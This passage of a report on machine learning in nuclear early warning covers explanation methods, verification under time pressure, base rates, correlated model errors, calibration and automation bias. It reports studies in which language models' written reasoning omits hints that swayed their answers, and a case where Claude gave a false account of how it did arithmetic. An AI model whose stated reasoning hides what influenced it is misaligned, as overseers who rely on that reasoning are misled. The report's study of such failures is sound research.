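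A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network interpreted them. If the network mistakes sunlit cloud for a plume, the map will highlight the cloud, and a hurried officer might take the highlighting as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues found a worse problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned, and then drew the maps again. With some popular methods the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been explaining what the networks had learned. Other methods, including the simple one described above, passed the test. The result is old, and developers can now run the same test before adopting a method, but it is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible.

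A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, if the object had accelerated a little more slowly, the score would have fallen below the alarm threshold. Software finds such changes by rerunning the classifier on altered inputs, perhaps thousands of times, which takes seconds for a small network. Anyone can confirm the answer by running the altered case. But many changes may have the same effect, and the software has to pick one to display. It may also pick a track that no real rocket could follow.

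The same idea can test the reasons a language model gives. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors in the prompt that the model's reasoning presented as decisive, then comparing the new answer with what the reasoning implied. Suppose a model's summary rates an attack as likely and gives fuel trucks at a missile base as the reason. An analyst could delete mentions of the trucks from the source reports and ask again. If the rating stayed the same, the trucks were probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

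The explanation an official is most likely to see is a language model's written reasoning, since many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a test of whether such reasoning is faithful. Its researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and, when the hint influenced the answer, checked whether the reasoning showed that it had. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

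Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs, and the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another, so one model's rate is a poor predictor of another's. The reasoning was least likely to acknowledge the hint when the prompt attributed an earlier answer to the model itself (35.5 per cent) or when the user suggested an answer (53.9 per cent).

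Both kinds of hint could easily occur by accident in an operations room. An analyst's question may reveal what the analyst suspects, and the software may have produced an assessment an hour earlier. If Young's findings apply there, either could shift a new assessment without appearing among its stated reasons. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the model's working in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in its final answers in only 28.6 per cent. A busy official would probably see only the final answer.

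These numbers are rough. Young had previously scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A multiple-choice quiz with a planted hint is also very different from an intelligence assessment.

Other experiments test whether individual reasoning steps affect the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers worked out which new answer should follow if a written step were changed, then altered the model's internal numbers for that step. On that test, 76.9 per cent of the steps had a real effect on the answer, against 11.3 per cent when the researchers altered a random position. The more common test, which edits the written text and looks for a change in the answer, gave 88.2 per cent on the same items. Most of the stated reasoning therefore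 did contribute to the answer, although the usual test somewhat overstates how much.

Readers may still be unable to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences of self-checking looked equally routine, but one made no difference while the other caught a sign error and raised the probability of the eventual answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

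They also found that the written reasoning often came after the answer was largely settled. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 61 per cent of responses were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step onwards, compared with 24 per cent with it switched off. These are small models doing mathematics, and larger ones writing about troop movements may behave differently.

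Even faithful reasoning takes time to read. With extended reasoning, the responses Du and colleagues studied ran to hundreds of steps, and some to more than a thousand. If we guess that a step has 15 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading 400 steps would take 24 minutes.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one particular thing in a network's internal numbers, could be much quicker. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. The probes ran before the model began its written reasoning, yet they did as well as a second language model that read all of it. But engineers have to know in advance what to look for, and there may be no probe for an unexpected fault in a crisis.

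Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, which traces a model's internal computation. Researchers identify patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, work out which patterns feed into which, and draw the result as a graph. They can then test the graph by changing the activity and observing the effect on the output. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. After they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

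The method can also expose a false explanation. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the one, as taught in school. Internally, one path had roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

Some of that effort is now easier to automate. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group and label the parts of each graph, which can take a researcher one to two hours. Their software cost between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph. It found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, but its labels were too coarse to capture how the model did arithmetic. Drawing the graph also takes time. In *DifFRACT* (2026),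 which applies tracing to image generators, it took an average of 23 minutes for one model and 46 for another on a single high-end chip. More chips or a simpler network might cut that considerably.

The tracing tools that Anthropic (2025) released publicly work on models with downloadable parameters, so a military that bought access to a closed model would need the vendor's help to trace it. Tracing is probably most useful in the months before a crisis, when engineers might discover that a classifier had learned to recognise a particular satellite's recording format instead of the missile. If the classifier were retrained, they would have to repeat at least some of the tracing.

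### Explaining a finding and verifying it

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a classifier's score does not establish whether a missile is on its way. Suppose the classifier gave a score of 0.93 because the object was bright, hot and apparently rising, and the explanation correctly lists those reasons. The object could still be sunlight on high cloud. A matching radar track would give an officer good reason to believe there was a missile, even if the officer had no idea why the score was high.

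Wood and Rebera give a simple example of verification without explanation. An opaque program used by security staff flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action, without needing to know why the program made the mistake.

That works because people can see for themselves whether someone is carrying a weapon. Missile data are harder to check by eye. A trained operator may recognise a plume in the raw infrared frames, but a president could not.

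An officer can also ask about a finding's provenance, the record of which data, tools and people produced it. The record could show which satellite supplied the data, whether they came from an exercise, which version of the software processed them, and whether a language model drafted any of the text. In the 1979 training-tape alarm, asking where the data came from would have been more useful than asking why the computer reported missiles. Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence, so the record has to be attached to the finding before anyone needs it. If engineers could reliably provide only one of the two, a record of an alert's sources would be more useful than the reasoning behind it.

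An independent source, such as radar, is better still because its errors have different causes from the classifier's. Separate reports are not necessarily independent. A language model's summary may simply repeat the classifier's finding, and two classifiers trained on the same examples may share a mistake.

Explanations help with verification when they point to something a person can check. If a saliency map colours one corner of the frame, the operator can test that part of the detector. If a language model's explanation mentions fuel trucks at a certain base at six in the morning, an analyst can open the report and see whether they were there. That check is useful even if the trucks played no part in how the model reached its assessment. However, a true but minor fact may lend credibility to a conclusion it barely supports.

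Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that checking a machine finding could use up the time that AI is supposed to save in nuclear early warning. High accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare mistake in the case at hand, and neural networks can make errors that no person would make. Opacity adds delay if officers try to understand the software's reasons. They conclude that the stakes require systematic checks, which could leave leaders with less time than they had before AI.

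The time a classifier saves should be weighed against the time taken by any checks it adds. If it saves 90 seconds but requires two minutes of new checks, the president has 30 seconds less to decide. Checks that officers already did before machine learning was proposed, such as waiting for radar confirmation, shouldn't count against the software. Officers can also do some checks while colleagues are dialling advisers into the conference, so these needn't delay the decision. A military could measure in exercises how many new checks the software requires.

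### Five minutes at a warning desk

On Blair's schedule, the warning team gives its first confidence rating at minute 4, and the STRATCOM commander starts to brief the president at minute 9. Any check between the two has to fit in five minutes. Suppose that a classifier has scored several satellite tracks as missiles, each at about 0.93, and that a language model has drafted a paragraph concluding that the adversary has been preparing a strike for two days.

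The times below are guesses for a well-prepared team, except for the radar time, which comes from Blair, and the last two rows, which are based on the reading-time estimate and tracing results above.

| Check | Time needed | Does it fit? | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the provenance record | 30 seconds | Yes, if software compiled it in advance | Whether the data are live and come from working sensors |
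| Look at the raw infrared frames | 1 minute | Yes, for a trained operator | Whether the tracks look like plumes to a person |
| Compare a second satellite | 1 minute | Yes, if one has a view of the area | Whether the heat source also appears from another angle |
| Open the report behind one claim in the paragraph | 2 minutes | Yes, for one claim | Whether that claim matches its source |
| Examine a saliency map | 30 seconds | Yes | Whether the score depends on a strange part of the picture |
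| Run a prepared set of counterfactuals | 1 minute | Yes | Whether a small change would reverse the finding |
| Wait for radar | Until minute 10 at the earliest | No | Whether there are solid objects on matching paths |
| Read the language model's full reasoning | About 24 minutes | No | What the model wrote before answering, which may omit what influenced it |
| Trace the internal computation | Tens of minutes to hours | No | Part of what produced the output |

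Each of the first six checks fits in the five minutes available, but together they take six, so an officer working alone could not do them all. The four that examine evidence take four and a half minutes, which leaves half a minute to report the results. The two explanations, the saliency map and the counterfactuals, take another minute and a half, and a sensible officer would usually skip them. A larger team could do all six checks at once, though someone would still have to put the results together.

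By minute 9, the team might have ruled out a training tape and a broken detector, and found reflected sunlight much less likely. It could not have ruled out a fault in the software that processes data from both satellites. It would have checked one claim in the paragraph about the adversary's intentions, but the paragraph's conclusion could still be wrong even if that claim was accurate. In a fair briefing, the team would say that two satellites have detected what look like missile plumes, that it is too early for radar to confirm them, and that the judgement about intentions has barely been checked.

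The classifier's finding would be much easier to check if the same five minutes ran from minute 10 to minute 15, because radars may detect the objects by then. Radar detection would be stronger evidence than any explanation of the classifier's score. The paragraph about intentions would be no easier to check than before. An attack by submarine missiles might leave no comparable time for checking.

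Scharre's premise that nobody would have time to check a finding is therefore too broad. It seems right for judgements about an adversary's intentions, and for satellite detections before radar can confirm or refute them. Once radar data arrive, officers can check whether missiles are in flight without understanding the network, if the radars are working and cover the direction of the attack.

### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

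Some people would say that all this holds machines to a standard that nobody else meets. An experienced analyst may recognise a missile plume without being able to say how, and as Anthropic notes, even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how human brains work. Similarly, a pilot can trust an altimeter without understanding how it works. In both cases, a record of being right justifies the trust. On this view, a classifier with an excellent record in relevant tests deserves more trust than an eloquent analyst with a mediocre one, whether or not anyone can explain its scores.

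Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what the system does. They doubt that such judgement can be reduced to rules, and want training to develop it instead. This is plausible for much military work. But in nuclear warning, officers can gain plenty of experience with false tracks and test launches and none with a large attack, so it is hard to know how reliable their intuitions about one would be.

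The comparison with people and instruments is also inexact. A supervisor can question an analyst, and colleagues usually know what kinds of mistakes analysts make. The user of an ordinary instrument may not understand how it works, but its designers do. They know, for example, that an altimeter that measures air pressure will be wrong if someone enters the wrong reference pressure. The designers of a large neural network may not know what would make it fail, and a good record on ordinary cases may not show where the strange errors that Amoroso and colleagues describe will occur.

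This makes the argument from reliability depend heavily on the test data, but doesn't defeat it. The Space Force's filter for false tracks is a favourable case because its developers have plenty of past tracks to test it on and many of the conditions recur, including the same satellites and sunlight and familiar types of rocket. If they keep some tracks out of training and the filter sorts those correctly, officers have a good reason to trust it on similar tracks, even if nobody can explain its scores.

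The same record is much less informative about a large attack. Developers can simulate one, but trust in the filter then depends on how realistic the simulation is. A language model's account of what an adversary intends is even harder to test, because there have been few nuclear crises and historians still argue about what the leaders in them intended. Even where good test data exist, the rarity of real attacks limits what anyone can infer about a particular alarm from a low error rate.

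In five minutes, the officer could also check how closely the present case resembles those in the tests. Software can estimate this almost at once, although it may miss an important difference. If the new track closely resembles thousands of rocket launches that the classifier identified correctly, the officer has a reason to take a score of 0.93 seriously. But if the tests included nothing like it, their results don't show how reliable that score is.

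## What an alarm proves when real attacks almost never happen

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on both the sensor's error rates and the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in general. If a sensor catches almost every attack and hardly ever raises a false alarm, an officer who overlooks the base rate might conclude from an alarm that an attack is almost certainly under way, even when attacks are too rare to justify that conclusion.

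### One alarm in a calm hour

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the alarm. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 1 in 4 becomes odds of 1 to 3:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong an alarm is as evidence of an attack. It is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack.

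In this example with invented numbers, a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, so an alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. In a calm period, the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying those odds by 9,900 gives about 0.099, or roughly 1 to 10, so the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is about 9 per cent.

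Counting hours gives the same answer. Ten million calm hours would contain 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. The other hours would produce about 1,000 false alarms. So of roughly 1,100 alarms, 99 would be real.

Even the 9 per cent is probably too high for peacetime, because it is based on a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack each hour, or about one attack every 11 years. If attacks came once in 1,100 years instead, the probability that the same alarm signalled a real attack would be about 0.1 per cent.

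A 9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still a good reason to wake the president, but a terrible basis for launching missiles. How high the probability should be before a leader acts depends on the harm each mistake would do, so Bayes' rule can't settle it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on American warning systems, distinguishes missed signals from false alerts. A more sensitive alarm will usually miss fewer signals but produce more false alerts. The paper also warns that there may be too little evidence to estimate these probabilities precisely. That warning applies most to the base rate.

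### The same alarm in a crisis

If two nuclear states are close to war and the chance of an attack in the next hour is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor means that an attack is about 91 per cent likely. An officer who takes alarms more seriously in a crisis is therefore reasoning well, provided the estimate of the danger is right.

The odds of an attack after an alarm are proportional to the odds before it, so anyone who overestimates the earlier odds a hundredfold will overestimate the later ones a hundredfold too. If an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, officers who believe the chance of attack beforehand was 1 in 1,000, when it was really 1 in 100,000, will put the alarm's chance of being real at 91 per cent. A language model's mistaken summary of an adversary's intentions could cause such an overestimate even if every sensor reading was accurate.

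Such a summary could also lead officers to count the same alarm twice. Suppose the model's inputs include the sensor alert, and it correctly estimates a 9 per cent chance of attack. An officer who does not know the alert was included would treat 9 per cent as the chance of attack before the alarm, then raise it to 99.9 per cent because of the alarm, even though there was only a single alarm in a calm hour. A provenance record that listed the alert among the summary's sources would let the officer avoid this mistake.

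American warning officers have long used something like a base rate, though not as a calculation. *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), the technical companion to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model of accidental nuclear war, compares strategic intelligence to the starting probability in Bayes' rule. It quotes an older account by Bruce Blair, in which NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Blair warned that international tension and one false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

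His account may no longer match current procedure. As a rule of thumb, it was crude but not absurd, because in the invented example a crisis and a single alarm justify 91 per cent confidence. But a sensor fault often passes in minutes, while a mistaken belief about an adversary can last for months and distort how people interpret every alarm in that time.

Barrett and colleagues also report that, in a crisis, officers would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons. If an outage occurred in 1 in 100 calm hours, and half of all attacks began with an outage (both figures are again invented), the likelihood ratio of an outage would be 50. The ratio for the alarm in the example is about 200 times as large.

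The 91 per cent figure also depends on false alarms being as rare in a crisis as in peacetime, but a crisis may bring more missile tests, more aircraft in the air and more interference with sensors. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the probability would fall from 91 to about 50 per cent.

Even if the false-alarm rate were known, no one could predict when the next false alarm would occur. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses false alarms to illustrate inherent randomness, the kind of uncertainty that further study cannot remove. American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Over 30 days, a sensor that averages one false alarm per 10,000 hours would have about a 7 per cent chance of producing at least one.

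### How much a second sensor adds

If a second, equally good sensor with independent errors also raises an alarm in a calm hour, the officer multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900 again, and the probability rises from 9 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a satellite's warning against a radar.

The second multiplication is valid only if the second sensor does not tend to repeat the first one's false alarms. If it repeats half of them, its likelihood ratio drops from 9,900 to about 2, and the probability of an attack rises only from 9 to about 16 per cent.

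| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability of attack when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a rare shared fault removes most of the benefit of a second alarm. A fault that causes just 1 in 100 false alarms would hardly show up in ordinary testing, but it raises the chance that both alarms are wrong from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11.

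Satellites and radars have different physical weaknesses, but software can give them a common one. If the same trained model cleans up the data from both, a fault in the model may cause errors in both. If a fusion program looks harder for a radar track wherever a satellite has reported a plume, some of the tracks it finds will be false ones that result from the satellite's mistakes. Shanahan expects errors to spread this way once several AI models are embedded across connected platforms, so that a small error in one place has a disproportionate effect elsewhere.

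Separate models can also share errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes three ways this can happen. Developers may train different designs on the same dataset, use overlapping inputs, or adapt the same foundation model (a large general model trained in advance) to different tasks. All three seem likely in missile warning, which has few datasets and few contractors.

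A good deal of evidence shows that language models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three rival companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models tend to agree more on their wrong answers if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. The more accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, so making models more accurate may not solve the problem. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

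A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

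The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a set of financial documents. The models' patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.43 under his original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading. None of these experiments involved warning sensors, and language models get quiz questions wrong far more often than a good sensor raises a false alarm, so their correlations don't belong in the table above.

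### Why a confidence score is not the probability of an attack

A classifier's score of 0.93 for a satellite track probably doesn't account for how rare real attacks are, though it may appear to. The score can be trusted as the probability that the track is a missile only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 93 per cent of the tracks it scores at 0.93 are missiles.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of real and false cases used to calibrate it. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks. A score of 0.93 would then correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 that a track is a missile. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real event, the odds would be 13 divided by 1,200, or about 0.011, so a track with the same score would have about a 1 per cent chance of being a missile.

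Engineers know how to make this correction, and they have the counts they need for missile launches, but nobody has them for attacks. The real events in the Space Force's figures presumably include test launches and missiles fired in other countries' wars, so even a perfect missile detector would leave the president unsure whether the United States was under attack.

Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on several sets of questions. In one set, the model was given only a person's sex and a minimum age. It had to guess the age at which the person would die and state its confidence that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. Sánchez recorded the stated confidence of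 newer models, which had to find their answers in a folder that also held irrelevant documents.

| Test | Average stated confidence | How often right |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: 11 models, all questions | 88% | 79% |
| The same models, age at death to within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| The same models, age at death to within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Sánchez: GPT-5.6 Sol, answers it rated 90 or above | 98.4% | 81.4% |
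| Sánchez: Fable 5, answers it rated 90 or above | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Michael and colleagues found that the models, like people in psychologists' studies, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. An adversary's intentions are among the hardest things to judge. However, the five models in the study that reason at length before answering were well calibrated on the age questions, with an average confidence of 53.5 per cent and an average score of 54.2. Sánchez's gaps may be too large, because an audit found that his grading software had marked some correct answers wrong.

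Newer models are not reliably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. One of Google's more recent models had the worst score.

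A warning centre could therefore test models for calibration and reject the worst. It could also replace self-reported confidence with a better measure, such as how well a model's answers agree across several formats. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), five models had self-reported confidence of 88.9 to 99.5 per cent but were right 65.5 to 76.2 per cent of the time. Measuring confidence by agreement instead reduced the calibration error by 45 to 63 per cent. However, a nuclear crisis would differ from the familiar kinds of questions used in all such tests.

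### Calibration when conditions change

For a warning classifier, distribution shift (conditions unlike those in the training data) might come from a new type of rocket, an ageing detector or many missiles in flight at once. Its effect on calibration is worse than a loss of accuracy alone, because users may see no sign that accuracy has fallen. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an influential result by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration deteriorates under shift even where accuracy partly holds up.

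More recent work on images is somewhat encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Models adapted from large foundation models stayed much better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several models improved calibration further, so a group of models can be useful even when they share some errors. But improving calibration under these changes often worsened it on ordinary data.

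*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that the newer image models tested were underconfident on familiar pictures, contrary to the common assumption that neural networks are overconfident. Moving to unfamiliar pictures tends to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, so these models often became better calibrated there.

The standard remedy is to adjust a trained model's scores to match its accuracy on a set of known cases. In the same experiments, this worked very well on familiar images, cutting one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. But as Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images more severely, the benefit shrank, and another model's adjusted scores became worse than its original ones.

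A warning centre that adjusted its classifier on peacetime tracks could be in the same position on the first day of a war. We don't know whether it would be, because none of these tests used infrared satellite data, and Hekler and colleagues found that results from web photographs carried over poorly to medical images. The only safe way to learn how a missile classifier behaves when its input data change is to test that classifier on changes like those it will encounter in use.

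### What simulated attacks can and cannot supply

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no real data for that test. Engineers can simulate one, because they know a lot about how rocket plumes radiate and how missiles move, and they have recordings of single launches to combine. A simulation can show 300 plumes at once, add cloud and sensor noise, and repeat the attack thousands of times with small changes.

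If the classifier loses half the tracks when plumes overlap in such a test, the engineers have found a fault that no peacetime recording would have shown. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the classifier can cope with the attacks its designers imagined. Roschewitz and colleagues note that results from artificial changes to images do not always hold for real changes.

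Simulation cannot supply a base rate for attacks. Developers choose how common attacks are in the simulated data, and a classifier trained on that data may produce scores that reflect that frequency. Simulation also cannot show how an adversary would behave, or how often a real crisis would produce strange but innocent signals. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

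Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate affects what an alarm means more than uncertainty about the detection rate does. In the invented example, the 99 per cent detection rate would have to come mostly from simulation. If it were really 50 per cent, the probability that a calm-hour alarm signalled a real attack would be about 5 per cent instead of 9. That would hardly change a leader's decision, though the missed attacks would matter a great deal. The false-alarm rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, which would change the probability far more. Fortunately, engineers can count false alarms in peacetime.

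### How long a clean record has to be

Measuring a false-alarm rate by counting takes time, however. Suppose a sensor has run for *n* hours without a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is *p* in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

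To show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 hours, the sensor must therefore run for about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, without a false alarm. One false alarm in that time raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years. Barrett and colleagues' model includes a Bayesian estimate for events that have never happened, which gives nearly the same bound for a record this long.

Almost none of those hours would fall in a crisis. A month-long crisis like that of October and November 1962 lasts 720 hours. Even with no false alarms in that time, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate in a crisis would be 1 in 240. At that rate, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, the probability that an alarm was real would be about 19 per cent, not 91. The true false-alarm rate might be far lower, but the crisis record would be too short to show it.

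Each retrained version also starts its live record from zero. If engineers retrain a classifier every three months, no version accumulates more than about 2,200 hours of live operation, which supports a bound of about 1 in 730. Any serious programme would also run each new version on years of recorded data, which may take only a few hours and removes most of the waiting. But this works only with recordings that were not used in training or tuning, and the recordings contain no more crises than the original years did. Their hours are also not fully independent, since the same satellites record the same glints in the same seasons.

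Shared errors are even harder to rule out. To show that a second sensor repeats fewer than 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms, engineers would need about 300 false alarms from the first with no repeats. If the first sensor produces one false alarm every 10,000 hours, collecting that many would take more than 340 years. Engineers would instead have to test the two systems on lesser false tracks, which occur thousands of times a month, and hope that serious false alarms have similar causes.

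The same rule gives a rough upper limit on the base rate. Fifty years without a nuclear attack on the United States is about 438,000 hours, so the limit is about 1 in 146,000 per hour. It is a poor guide to the risk next month, because the world has changed too much over that time for the hours to be comparable. But it suggests that the calm-hour figure of 1 in 100,000 was somewhat high.

All of this assumes that false alarms arise by accident. An adversary who can deceive sensors can choose when false alarms occur, so a rate measured in peacetime would not predict the rate in a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an enemy might create false alarms so that operators become reluctant to believe a real one, and exploit their usually correct belief that a surprise attack is unlikely.

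### Whether learned classifiers could still improve on today's systems

The same arithmetic applies to rule-based systems, which need just as many hours without a false alarm to prove the same false-alarm rate. Existing systems have raised false alarms. According to Barrett and colleagues, American officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences, the lowest level of formal alert, each year from 1977 to 1983. Zero or two a year became threat assessment conferences, the next level up.

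A learned classifier should therefore be compared with the system it would replace or assist. If it removed 80 per cent of false alarms without missing any attacks, as the Space Force hopes its filter will do for false tracks, the chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 9 to 33 per cent in the example's calm hour and from 91 to 98 per cent in the crisis. Both are real improvements, and a developer could demonstrate the reduction in false alarms on past data.

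It is harder to show that the classifier misses nothing. If the 100,000 past tracks in the Space Force team's study contained 1 real event for every 1,200 false ones, they included only about 83 real events. Even if the classifier caught all 83, by the 3/*n* rule it could still drop as many as 1 real missile in 28. A large attack would still be hard to miss entirely, because the classifier would have to drop every track.

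It also matters which false alarms the classifier removes. The conference figures suggest that officers were already dismissing nearly all of them at the first level. A classifier that cut these from 255 a year to 51 would save the officers a lot of work. But if it let through the one or two most convincing false alarms, a president would be about as likely as before to hear of an attack that wasn't happening.

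## How readily people defer to machine findings

A convincing false alarm does harm only if people act on it. Scharre expects warning staff to defer to software that has worked well for them, and Aguirre doubts that officers would contradict it. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of deference since the 1990s. More recent experiments include some with soldiers and cadets, and one set in an imaginary nuclear crisis.

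Researchers study both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. Whether someone is making either mistake depends on how reliable the machine is. An officer who follows an excellent classifier isn't showing automation bias, even when it turns out to be wrong. Many experiments only measure things like how often people change their answer after seeing a machine's advice, so their results may not show whether people were making either mistake.

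### Why people might defer

The oldest explanation for this deference is that it saves effort. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automated aids as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". Watching instruments is tiring, and an aid that usually notices trouble gives people a reason to stop. Some of this is deliberate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how military users can hand technical and tactical detail to software and spend more time on higher-level choices. This division of labour is sensible as long as the details are right.

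Saving effort can't explain every case. The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. An officer who reports a missile without opening the infrared frames saves time, but one who opens them, sees nothing like a plume and still reports a missile does not. The second officer must trust the classifier more than his or her own eyes.

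People's trust in a machine's findings could come from its good record. If a classifier was right about the last thousand tracks, doubting its next classification is usually a waste of time, so trusting it is mostly reasonable. That trust becomes a mistake when the record doesn't cover the present case.

Another motive for deferring is to share responsibility. An officer who wrongly dismisses an alarm has made a personal mistake, whereas one who passes on a false alarm has followed procedure and shares the blame with the software's developers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research suggesting that people who work with machines tend to blame the machine for mistakes. But he also expects that leaders who followed a machine into a failed war could face censure or lose office. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point to another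 well-established finding, that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. These motives may make it easier for a warning officer to pass the alarm on but easier for a president, at least at first, to do nothing. The experiments described below provide little evidence about these motives because none of the volunteers had a career at stake.

People may also believe that machines are objective. Communication researchers call this the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that computers give accurate answers because they have no moods or ambitions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that about 46 per cent agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Precise numbers might strengthen this impression, since a score of 0.93 looks like a measurement even if it is badly calibrated, while "probably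 a missile" sounds like an opinion. This seems plausible, but the experiments below don't directly support it because they never compared a precise figure with a vague one.

### The early experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early test in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Volunteers in a simulated flight had to watch a set of instruments and respond to events. Some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

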